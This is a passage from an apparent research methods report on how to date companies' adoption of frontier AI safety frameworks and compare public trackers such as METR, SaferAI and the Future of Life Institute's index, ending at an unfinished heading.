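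Companies have no exact equivalent of enactment, so recording their policies in a legislative format can produce misleading dates. AGORA, the policy archive that ETO runs at Georgetown University, has fields for the dates when a document was "proposed" and "enacted". Its entry for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists 19 September 2023 as the proposed date and 15 October 2024, when this revised version took effect, as the enacted date. The entry for OpenAI's beta framework (2023) lists 18 December 2023 in both fields, and the entry for version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) has no enacted date. A researcher who downloaded only the "enacted" column would conclude that OpenAI adopted first, that Anthropic followed ten months later and that Google DeepMind's first framework never took effect.

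The date of public release is the best default for explaining which companies adopt early, late or never. Public release is an act of the company, outsiders can usually check it, and the Seoul signatories promised it. The other dates should have their own columns.

### First-publication dates for the twelve frameworks

Five of the twelve companies on METR's list give a clear date in their own publications. Anthropic announced its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023 on its cover. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. Naver (2024) issued a press release on 17 June 2024, and its English document gives the same day as the "Initial Publication Date". Cohere announced its framework on 11 February 2025.

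The table dates adoption from the earliest public version of each company's framework, including drafts and betas. "Unconfirmed" means the date does not come from a dated statement by the company.

| Company | First publication | Evidence | Rival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Company announcement and printed effective date | 15 October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect |
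| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Date printed on the document | 15 April 2025, release of version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Company announcement | Early 2025, target for full implementation |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Press release and printed date | 7 August 2024, English web version |
| Magic | Unconfirmed: by September 2024 | Outside reports from 2024 that mention the policy | None found |
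| G42 | Unconfirmed: probably 6 February 2025 | Digits in the file's web address | None found |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed: probably 9 February 2025 or later, and by March | File name and METR's March 2025 list | 7 February 2025, also in the file name |
| xAI | Unconfirmed: 10 February 2025 (draft) | File name | 20 February 2025 (second draft); 20 August 2025 (final version) |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Company announcement | None found |
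| Meta | Unconfirmed: by March 2025 | METR's March 2025 list | None found |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed: by March 2025 | METR's March 2025 list | None found |
| Nvidia | Unconfirmed: by March 2025 | METR's March 2025 list | August 2025, when the current text took effect |

Naver's date changes an earlier result. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024 but did not include Naver, which had published in June. Adding Naver raises the number of early adopters among the sixteen original Seoul signatories from three to four. On METR's list, this raises the hazard to September 2024 from 0.19 to 0.25 (4/16) and lowers the hazard to December 2025 from 0.54 to 0.50 (6/12). The hazard therefore doubles between the two intervals instead of nearly tripling.

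The dates in the table are also too imprecise to show how many companies published on time. Four of the sixteen original signatories had definitely published by 10 February 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver. G42 probably had too. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may have, and xAI had if a draft counts. Cohere published one day later, which was on time only if the deadline was the summit's last day. So even if every document on METR's list counts as a framework, the share that published on time could be anywhere from 4 in 16 (25%) to 10 in 16 (63%).

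METR's list looks only roughly chronological, so its order does not establish the missing dates. Cohere comes before xAI, even though Cohere's announcement is a day later than the date in xAI's file name.

### xAI's draft

xAI (2025) described its first text as the "first draft iteration" of a risk management framework. The only indication of its date is the file name, which begins "2025.02.10", the first day of the Paris summit. A second file has the date 20 February in its name. In it, xAI still used the phrase "first draft iteration" but had added an exception allowing its Grok models to answer dangerous requests if the information is already easy to find. The final version from xAI has the printed date 20 August 2025.

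xAI was on time if adoption is dated from the first draft, ten days late if it is dated from the second, and 191 days late if it is dated from the final version. A coder could easily use the second draft's date by mistake, because METR's March 2025 report links to that draft.

There is a reasonable case for the February date. The draft was public, it was xAI's own, and it covered weapons and loss of control in some detail. METR listed it alongside the other frameworks. The Paris deadline also probably explains why xAI published an unfinished document that day, and a study of that deadline should count such responses.

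But xAI had not yet adopted much. It expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model it was then selling or building. The thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology, and xAI said it would set the real ones for misuse in a future version. It planned to release an update within three months, by 10 May, but missed that deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the draft as "not implemented".

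The placeholders in xAI's draft do not meet the content rule set out earlier, which requires a threshold tied to a halt. The August version meets it because xAI made deployment conditional on meeting its limit for answers to restricted questions. xAI's adoption date should therefore be 20 August 2025, with 10 February recorded separately as the release of a draft. AI Lab Watch considers the thresholds present in the draft and missing from the final version, so a study should also report its results using the February date.

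The choice of date affects which explanations look plausible. A February date suggests that the Paris summit prompted the adoption. An August date falls 18 days after the European rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so the law may also have prompted it.

### OpenAI's beta

OpenAI's first framework was also labeled provisional, and there were good reasons at the time to treat it as unfinished. OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and filled its scorecard, the table meant to show each model's risk levels, with made-up examples. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post written when the document came out, welcomed the beta but added, "It's not done, so it's too early to celebrate." The post also noted that the company said it was adopting a policy that was "clearly underspecified".

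OpenAI released an updated version without the beta label on 15 April 2025, almost 16 months after the beta. If that were the adoption date, OpenAI would be coded as one of the last companies to adopt a framework, although it was the second to publish one, and it would have missed the Paris deadline by 64 days.

The evidence for the earlier date is much stronger for OpenAI than for xAI. On its launch page, which *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and Cyber Daily both quote, OpenAI wrote "we are adopting the initial version". The beta set definite rules and did not restrict them to future models. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

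OpenAI also treated the beta as its policy afterwards. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI prepared for the Paris summit, gives December 2023 as the framework's publication date and describes the deployment rule as current. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases, starting with GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had already published results under the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* is "Version 2", which implies that the beta was version 1.

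Trackers are right to use December 2023 as the date of first adoption. For a study of implementation, a researcher might want evidence of use and could sensibly choose August 2024, the date OpenAI gives for GPT-4o's report on safety tests.

The words "draft" and "beta" are therefore poor guides. Companies can add them later. In its second version, Naver calls its 2024 framework a "Beta", a label that does not appear on the original's title page. A better rule is to use the first public version that meets the content test and that the company presents as its policy, whatever the label. This gives December 2023 for OpenAI and August 2025 for xAI. Google DeepMind stays at May 2024. Dragan and colleagues called that framework "exploratory" and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, but setting a target for full implementation is different from stating that the policy does not yet apply.

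The next table shows how the dating decision affects the hazard for the sixteen original signatories. To isolate that effect, every document on METR's list counts as a framework. The table also relies on the assumption that Meta and Microsoft published between October 2024 and March 2025.

| Dating rule | September 2023 to September 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
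| Count drafts and betas | 4/16 = 0.25 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Count OpenAI's beta but not xAI's draft | 4/16 = 0.25 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Count neither | 3/16 = 0.19 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The first and last rows cover the same documents and differ in only two dates. In the first row, adoption surges around the Paris summit and then stops, which looks like a pure deadline effect. In the last row, the surge is weaker and adoption continues through the summer.

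### Evidence for a date

The best evidence is a dated announcement by the company together with an independent record from the same time. For Google DeepMind, the independent record is *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024), a news story time-stamped 10:02 a.m. Eastern time on 17 May 2024, so the framework was out by then. News reports are less reliable for older events. For example, Çelebi places xAI's February draft at the Seoul summit, which took place nine months earlier.

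Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save copies of pages at irregular intervals. A saved copy of a framework proves that it was public by the date of the copy. An earlier copy of the company's policy page without the framework suggests that it was not yet out, although the company may have published it elsewhere on its site. Suppose an archive has a copy of the page from 3 February without the framework and one from 12 February with it. If the deadline was 10 February, using the date of the second copy would record the company as two days late, even though it may have met the deadline.

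File metadata can narrow the interval. A PDF usually contains a creation date, but this may be days before the file's release, and exporting the document again can reset it. Web servers often report when a file last changed, but moving the file to a new server may reset that date too. Neither date is enough on its own to establish when the document was published.

File names and addresses contain similar clues. The name of Amazon's file ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like a final text of 7 February with changes made on the 9th. G42's address contains the digits 1738822182, which, read as Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970), give 6 February 2025, shortly after 6 a.m. UTC. Someone probably uploaded the file then, but G42 could have linked to it later. These dates are inferred, so they should stay marked as unconfirmed until an archived page or an announcement supports them.

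Printed dates also need care. A "last updated" date, such as the one on xAI's final version, applies to the latest text and doesn't show whether an earlier version existed. Translations can change what a date means. The Korean edition from Naver (2024) describes 17 June 2024 as the day the company first established its framework, while the English edition refers to publication. Naver's press release confirms that the company published the framework that day, but without such a release a coder could mistake an internal approval for publication. The English web page from Naver (2024), which METR links to, is dated 7 August 2024, so a coder who used only that page would date adoption seven weeks late.

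Companies can replace a file without changing its address, and the address of Nvidia's framework contains no date or version number. METR listed an Nvidia framework in March 2025, but the current text took effect in August, so the current text is not evidence of what Nvidia first published. Lists also change. METR marked its entry for xAI "(Draft)" in March 2025 and had dropped the word by December because the entry now referred to the final version. Files also move, and xAI's draft of 20 February is available at a second address on the company's site (xAI, 2025). xAI has since issued further versions, including one dated 31 December 2025 and another dated 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

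The coder should save every file on the day of coding and record its address, the time of the download and a checksum (a short string computed from the file's contents). If the checksum is different at the next visit, the file has changed. The date on a web page can't replace these records. For example, METR's list of policies is dated 8 February 2025 but includes xAI, whose first draft has a file name dated two days later. METR must have either updated the page or seen the draft early.

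Time zones matter only near a deadline, but many of the releases were near one. Paris is nine hours ahead of California in February, so a document that xAI posted after 3 p.m. California time on 10 February came out on the 11th in Paris. Even without a deadline, a release can have two dates. The web address of The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* suggests that the story appeared at 9:16 a.m. in Seoul on 17 June, when it was still 16 June in New York. A workable rule is to use the company's local date, record the time in UTC if it is known, and decide before coding when the deadline passed and in which time zone.

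Each date also needs a record of its precision. METR's current page, *Published company policies*, gives only months. That is precise enough for a model with half-year periods, but not for determining whether a company met the deadline of 10 February 2025. Converting "February 2025" to the first of the month would code every company with that date as on time, and converting it to the 15th would code them all as five days late. It is safer to store the range of possible dates.

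| Company | Earliest | Latest | Precision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 17 June 2024 | Day | Press release |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 31 March 2025 | Range | Upload time (inferred) and METR's list |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 31 March 2025 | Range | File name (inferred) and METR's list |
| Microsoft | Not established | 31 March 2025 | Upper limit only | METR's list |

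Statistical models for uncertain dates can use these ranges directly, but nobody can recover them from a spreadsheet that contains only a guessed day.

### Double coding

The two coders should also date the documents separately under the same written rule, recording each date's precision and the evidence for it. They should calculate how well they agreed before they discuss differences and settle on final dates. They should publish this agreement figure, because agreement after discussion shows only that they compromised.

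Cohen's kappa, used earlier for deciding which documents count, treats every disagreement as equally serious. That is a poor fit for dates, where a difference of one month matters less than a difference of 16. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account, and it also works with missing values and more than two coders. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

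For dates, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the coders' answers for the same framework. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all pairs of answers, regardless of framework. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they do no better than chance.

Suppose the first coder dates each framework by its earliest public version. The second excludes versions labelled draft or beta, and dates Naver's framework by its English web page. The table shows the adoption dates each coder assigns, in months after September 2023.

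| Framework | First coder | Second coder | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 19 | 256 |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Naver | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| xAI | 17 | 23 | 36 |
| Cohere | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 296, so the observed disagreement is 296/6, or 49.3. The expected disagreement across all pairs of the twelve answers is 117.1. Alpha is 1 − 49.3/117.1, or 0.58, well below the 0.80 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliable data. Nearly all of the observed disagreement is over OpenAI's date. If the written rule had required both coders to accept the beta, alpha would have been 0.94.

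Despite that high figure, the coders could still disagree in a way that matters. Suppose the study also codes whether each company had published by 10 February 2025. Even with the coding of OpenAI settled, one coder would mark xAI as on time and the other as late. They would agree on five companies out of six, but kappa would be only 0.57, because most of the companies were on time, so the coders would often agree by chance. A study that uses both the date and punctuality should report agreement on each.

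## What METR, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and other trackers record

The list of twelve adopters used so far comes from METR, one of several outside bodies that keep a tracker (a list, rating or index that records which companies have frameworks). SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch have also kept trackers. The figures in these trackers sometimes conflict, mostly because the organizations set out to record different things. None designed its tracker for event-history analysis.

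### How the trackers work

METR keeps an index of documents that gives the title, link and date of each company's policy, along with any earlier versions. It aims to make the texts easier to discuss, compare and criticise, and has no fixed schedule for updates. METR counted twelve companies by March 2025 and still twelve that December. By November 2026, Anthropic's entry listed nine versions.

SaferAI grades the text of each framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve frameworks. For each criterion, the scorer uses a checklist to choose one of seven levels, from 0% (the framework does not mention the practice) to 100% (exemplary). Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. The paper is written for companies that want to improve their frameworks, and for regulators,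 investors and campaigners.

The criteria have different weights, but the four dimensions they belong to count equally. These are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Anthropic's overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%

This is the highest of the twelve scores. OpenAI follows with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere is last with 8%, and the median is 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 51%. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, so a document that scores 18% can still be a framework.

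One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores. This is a serious check, but it differs from the double coding described earlier because the reviewers started from existing scores.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, and a company's safety framework is only part of its grade. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for each domain, and the institute averaged them. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every domain.

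The index also has a separate entry on the Seoul commitments, and this is the part that looks most like adoption data. It shows whether each company signed the commitments, whether it has published a framework and how far it has put the framework into practice.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories nine days after the Paris deadline. It asked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of its promise, so its grades measure compliance. Ten companies fell short, six of the sixteen received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

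AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies on their safety work more broadly. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025 and that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after the version of the paper used here.

| Tracker | What it records | Companies covered | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Policies, versions and dates | 12 with frameworks in December 2025 | November 2026 or later |
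| SaferAI | A percentage score for each framework | 12 in the March 2026 paper | July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Letter grades, publication status and implementation | 9 | July 2026 |
| The Midas Project | Letter grades for keeping the Seoul promise | 16 | February 2025 report |
| AI Lab Watch | A percentage score for safety work overall | Leading developers | September 2025 |

### What the dates in the trackers can supply

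METR's list can fill two gaps in the earlier table of first-publication dates, where the evidence showed only that Meta and Microsoft had published by March 2025. A copy of the list from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February 2025.

Both dates fall before the Paris deadline of 10 February. If they are right, the minimum number of the sixteen original signatories that published on time rises from four to six. The maximum is still ten, so the share on time is between 38% and 63%. METR's list is a secondary source, so a coder should look for a company announcement or archived page to support each date.

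METR's list gave an exact day for the current version of a policy but only a month for older ones. The March 2026 copy gave 24 February 2026 as the date of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. By November, when version 3.4 was current, the list gave only "Feb 2026" for version 3.0. Coders who want exact days therefore need archived copies of the list as well as the latest one.

METR also misses some revisions. The Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, last updated on 14 July 2025. Eight months later, METR's list still had only the version from 3 February 2025. This omission is harmless for a study of first adoption, and even convenient because the original date stayed visible, but it would leave an event out of a study of revisions.

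The institute's index also misses some versions. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, but for Anthropic it lists version 3.2 of April 2026 and not version 3.3, which METR dates to May. For xAI it lists the framework of 20 August 2025 and not the later version dated 31 December 2025. The "last updated" date in the index is therefore the date of the latest version the institute used, which may not be the latest that exists.

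A bigger danger comes from the companies without frameworks. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute writes that there is no public safety framework, and then gives the joint Chinese commitments for reference, "last updated" in July 2025. For Mistral it does the same with the Seoul commitments and the date February 2026. (That date is probably a slip, since the UK government's page for the commitments records its last update as 7 February 2025.)

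Five of the nine companies have a framework. Using only the dates would also result in coding the other four as adopters, based on documents they signed but did not write.

### Publication and implementation codes

The Future of Life Institute's entries on the Seoul commitments changed for several companies between the last two editions of its *AI Safety Index*. The table compares the December 2025 edition with the Summer 2026 edition.

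| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, substantially implemented |
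| xAI | Published, substantially implemented | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | Published according to its survey answer, but no framework found | Not published |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not published |

xAI appears to have gone backwards. In the winter, however, the code came from xAI's own answer to the survey, where it chose "substantially implemented" from a list of options. In the summer xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the institute gave it a lower code. The change in source is enough to explain the change in code. xAI may also have let some of its procedures lapse, but these two entries cannot establish that.

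Meta's code changed in the other direction, apparently for the same reason. Meta did not answer the winter survey, and the institute marked its implementation as unclear. In the summer survey, Meta reported that its framework was substantially implemented, and the institute changed the code to match. Meta had also published a new framework in April 2026, so the two codes refer to different documents.

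The Future of Life Institute does not always follow a company's own account. In the summer survey, Google DeepMind chose the top option, "fully implemented", and wrote that this covered everything required by the policy and by the risks it had detected. The institute nevertheless coded the company's implementation as in progress and gave no reason in the entry. That may be a sensible reading, or staff may have carried over an older judgement. A coder therefore cannot assume that the codes are all self-reported or all outside assessments.

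The conflicting records on Z.ai affect how its adoption event is coded. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had published its framework and that implementation was in progress. The institute's full winter report repeats this answer but adds that the institute found no public framework online. A separate sheet of the winter results omits that caveat and lists the framework as published. By the summer, the framework was coded "not published".

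A dataset built from the short sheet would record Z.ai as having adopted a framework by December 2025 and later withdrawn it. No public document supports either event. Z.ai may have an internal policy or may have understood the question differently, but outsiders can check whether a framework was published, and none was found. Z.ai should therefore stay in the risk set.

The dataset needs a column that records whether each implementation code came from the company, the institute or an unknown source. If a company did not answer the survey, marking its implementation status as missing is safer than treating the new code as a change. Studies of publication can ignore the implementation codes.

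### Why ratings are not event data

Unlike an event, which is dated to when a company did something, a rating is dated to when it was published, and it can change while the company does nothing.

OpenAI's overall grade in the institute's index fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, although its framework was still version 2, from April 2025. Anthropic kept its C+, although it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 and then revised it again. Using changes in the overall grade to detect changes in a framework would therefore have produced a false positive for OpenAI and missed Anthropic's revisions. The institute also added two indicators on current harms and a new panel member between the editions, which makes small changes in the overall grade harder to interpret.

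SaferAI changed its rating method more sharply. For its first edition, in 2024, it judged all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the system cards that describe individual models. Its grades were out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a grade above 4 as "strong" risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was scoring frameworks on 65 criteria from 0% to 100%.

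Stelling and colleagues give good reasons for narrowing the scope. A framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its framework omits the practice, so the scorers could not tell whether it was still in use. Counting every document would also favor large companies, which publish more.

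The new scope nevertheless makes the two series incomparable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in 2024. Their commitments may have weakened, but the companies could also have lost credit for papers and system cards that SaferAI no longer counted. Converting the old grades to percentages would remove the difference in scale but not the difference in scope. SaferAI now intends to keep its method fixed, so a quality series should begin with the 2025 edition.

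SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute also handle non-publishers in ways that do not suit a study of adoption. SaferAI gives them no score, so a company that has yet to adopt a framework has a missing value, which statistical software may silently drop. The institute grades them in its safety frameworks domain, where DeepSeek and Mistral received an F but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, even though none of the four has published a framework. The institute explains that the ratings of the Chinese companies largely reflect the regulations around them. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

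Setting a minimum score would not solve the problem. The coding rule proposed earlier accepts Magic's policy and rejects Nvidia's, but SaferAI gives Magic 11% and Nvidia 16%, so any minimum low enough to include Magic would also include Nvidia. xAI has the same overall score as Nvidia, but it scores 5% for risk treatment against Nvidia's 14%, and 21% for risk analysis and evaluation against Nvidia's 11%. The overall score combines many qualities, and the presence of a threshold is a small part of it.

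After establishing who adopted a framework and when, a researcher can still use SaferAI's scores to examine whether early adopters wrote stronger frameworks than late ones. But each score applies only to the version SaferAI read. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, from May 2025, and does not measure the framework the company adopted in September 2023.

### How far the trackers depend on one another

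When two trackers agree, it is tempting to treat the agreement as confirmation. In several cases they share a source.

The Future of Life Institute takes both the structure of its safety frameworks domain and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The institute's panel does its own grading, so its judgements are separate from SaferAI's, but it may never have seen a passage in a framework that SaferAI overlooked.

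The two rankings are close for the five companies that both trackers cover and that have published frameworks. SaferAI ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The panel's grades for frameworks put them in the same order, except that Google DeepMind comes before Meta. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies:

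ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

The correlation of 0.9 partly reflects the shared evidence and comes from only five companies, so it is less reassuring than a correlation that high would normally be. The trackers also read different documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the Future of Life Institute used version 3.2 and a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

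Shared evidence also limits what a researcher gains by averaging the two trackers' scores. If both trackers use the same scale and have equal error variance, and their errors have correlation r, the average has (1 + r)/2 times the error variance of a single tracker. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent (r = 0), but reduces it by only 10% if r is 0.8. Nobody has measured r for these trackers, but there is no reason to assume that it is zero.

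SaferAI in turn relies on METR for part of the background. Stelling and colleagues refer readers to METR for a list of frameworks, and they score the same twelve companies that METR lists. The six signatories they name as having failed to publish also match METR's. This agreement is weak evidence that nobody else has published, because Stelling and colleagues may not have searched separately.

AI Lab Watch is less closely tied to the other trackers on frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute uses its record of safety research in another domain of the index, and SaferAI cites it on the differences between xAI's draft and final frameworks. Its overall results differ more. Stelling and colleagues report that it gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. They attribute the difference to scope, because AI Lab Watch also counts things such as research output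 and SaferAI looks only at explicit commitments.

Some trackers also have links to the companies they follow. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's scoring. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so others can check whether the scores were generous. Even a fair score is hard to interpret, because a framework written with help from the people who designed the criteria is likely to cover those criteria well, whether or not it is better in other respects. Removing G42 leaves the median score at 18%, but a study explaining framework quality with only twelve companies should report its results with and without G42.

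METR also introduced the concept of these policies, has written example drafts, and offers to support companies that are considering one. This work gives METR detailed knowledge of the documents, but contact with METR could also be one of the causes of adoption, so the source of the outcome data may have helped produce the outcome. A study of diffusion should try to record which companies had METR's help.

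The ratings may also influence companies. SaferAI publishes them partly because it believes companies often respond to public evaluation. If so, the data should include the release of each rating, with its date, as a possible cause of later revisions.

### Conflicting counts

In August 2024, METR counted three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A month later, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four. METR considered only policies "previously released" by the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The other paper had no such restriction and included Magic, which signed later.

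Neither count included Naver. METR's count of three is correct if it covers only policies released before the Seoul summit in May, since Naver published in June. But METR's later list shows that five frameworks existed by September 2024. Four of those five belonged to original signatories, which gives the 4/16 in the earlier hazard calculation.

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments and METR lists twelve frameworks, which leaves eight signatories without one. Stelling and colleagues name only six, omitting IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately.

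Both figures are defensible, but a list of companies built from SaferAI's paper alone would include only 18 signatories, because it would omit IBM and Samsung. Under the coding rule proposed earlier, these two companies have not adopted a framework, so they belong in the risk set. Leaving them out would raise the share of signatories with a framework on METR's list from 12/20 (60%) to 12/18 (67%).

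The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025 and that at least 12 companies "now have" one. The 12 is a total, not the number of companies that adopted a framework that year. It fits the dates already established: five companies had frameworks at the end of 2024 and 12 a year later, 2.4 times as many.

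The summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) wrongly presents this total as a count of new events, with 12 companies publishing frameworks "in 2025". Readers could make the same mistake with the phrase "published or updated" in the full 2026 report. Based on the available dates, seven companies first published frameworks in 2025: Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

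The difference is large enough to affect an estimate. Five of the twenty eventual signatories had adopted by the start of 2025, so if all twenty count as at risk, the hazard for 2025 is 7/15, or 0.47. Taking the Australian summary literally gives 12/20, or 0.60, and leaves no adoptions in 2023 and 2024. The abstract of SaferAI's paper could cause a similar error. It describes twelve companies as having published "following" the Seoul summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before it.

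METR lists ten of the sixteen original signatories as having published a framework, and The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of their promise. These are different groups, but at least four companies must be in both. Meta and xAI are two of them, because both had published a document by the time of the assessment and The Midas Project judged both to have fallen short.

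This disagreement is about what counts as keeping a promise, and choosing one figure to settle it would be a mistake. Publication and compliance need separate columns, as proposed earlier, so that a study of adoption can use the publication column and a study of broken promises can use the compliance column.

### Which tracker to use for what

| Task | Best starting point | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
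| Finding companies and documents | The list of Seoul signatories and METR's list | Add IBM, Samsung and companies that never signed |
| Dating first adoption | Archived copies of METR's list | Confirm each date with the company's own documents |
| Finding revisions | METR's list together with the institute's index | Each has missed versions that the other lists |
| Measuring quality | SaferAI's scores from 2025 onwards | Match each score to the version that SaferAI read |
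| Measuring implementation | The institute's survey | Record who supplied each answer |
| Checking performance at the Paris deadline | The Midas Project's tracker | It grades compliance, so look up publication separately |

METR is the best source for finding cases because it covers small companies such as Magic, and its December 2025 list also includes the signatories that had not published a framework. It is less useful for companies outside the Seoul process. The Future of Life Institute's index adds DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but it covers only nine companies, far too few for a main list. AI Lab Watch is a useful check on events up to September 2025, particularly for xAI, where it differs from the coding used here.

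No tracker's date should be treated as final. METR's dates are good enough for a first draft of the dataset, and they may be all a researcher needs for a model with half-year periods. But to determine whether Microsoft published two days before the deadline, a researcher still has to find Microsoft's announcement or an archived copy of its page.

Coders can best cross-check METR against a source that did not start from METR's list, such as company announcements or news reports from the time. The coder learns little from agreement between METR and SaferAI. Where METR and the Future of Life Institute disagree, as they do over the versions of Meta's framework, the coder should check the documents, record which tracker was wrong and keep both entries in the file.

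## Choosing which companies to follow and when to start the clock

A researcher who has settled the adoption dates still has to decide which companies belong in the risk set, and from what day.

### Three possible populations

The signatories of the Seoul commitments are the easiest population to defend. Two governments published the list, so any coder can reproduce it, and every company on it made the same promise. A researcher could instead follow all developers near the capability frontier, whether or not they signed, because their models are the most likely source of severe risks. Or the study could cover developers that exceed a legal threshold such as California's and now have to publish frameworks.

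The table shows which companies had a framework on METR's list as of December 2025. The frontier row uses the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index.

| Population | With a framework | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Original Seoul signatories | 10 of 16 (63%) | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |
| All Seoul signatories | 12 of 20 (60%) | The same six, 01.AI and MiniMax |
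| Companies in the index | 5 of 9 (56%) | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Developers above California's threshold | Unknown | Unknown |

The choice of population matters even though the three shares are close, because the companies without frameworks are mostly different ones. Only Mistral and Z.ai appear in all three lists. The other signatories without a framework include IBM and Samsung, which are large but not known for frontier models, and Inflection, which had lost nearly all its staff before it signed. In the index, the other two are Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, both leading Chinese developers. A researcher studying the signatories would probably suspect that companies far from the frontier see little reason to publish, while one studying the index would suspect that home country matters.

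A small calculation shows how much the population affects the second suspicion. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. If home country made no difference, the chance of all three being among the eight signatories without one would be

(8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.049

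For the three Chinese companies in the index, the chance is (4 × 3 × 2) / (9 × 8 × 7), or 0.048. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, so the chance for that group is 6/16, or 0.375. A study limited to those sixteen could not detect even a large effect of being Chinese.

The ranking of the shares also depends on what counts as a framework. The coding rule proposed earlier excludes the documents from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, which changes the shares to 8 of 16 (50%), 9 of 20 (45%) and 5 of 9 (56%). The companies in the index then have the highest share instead of the lowest.

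The companies covered by the laws are hard to list. Many report their revenue, but California's threshold also depends on the computing power used to train a model, which they often do not report. Registration in New York may eventually produce an official list. But a study that starts in 2023 cannot use the law to define its population, because California's duty to publish began only in January 2026. The law is more useful for a column recording when each company came under a duty to publish.

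### Selection into signing

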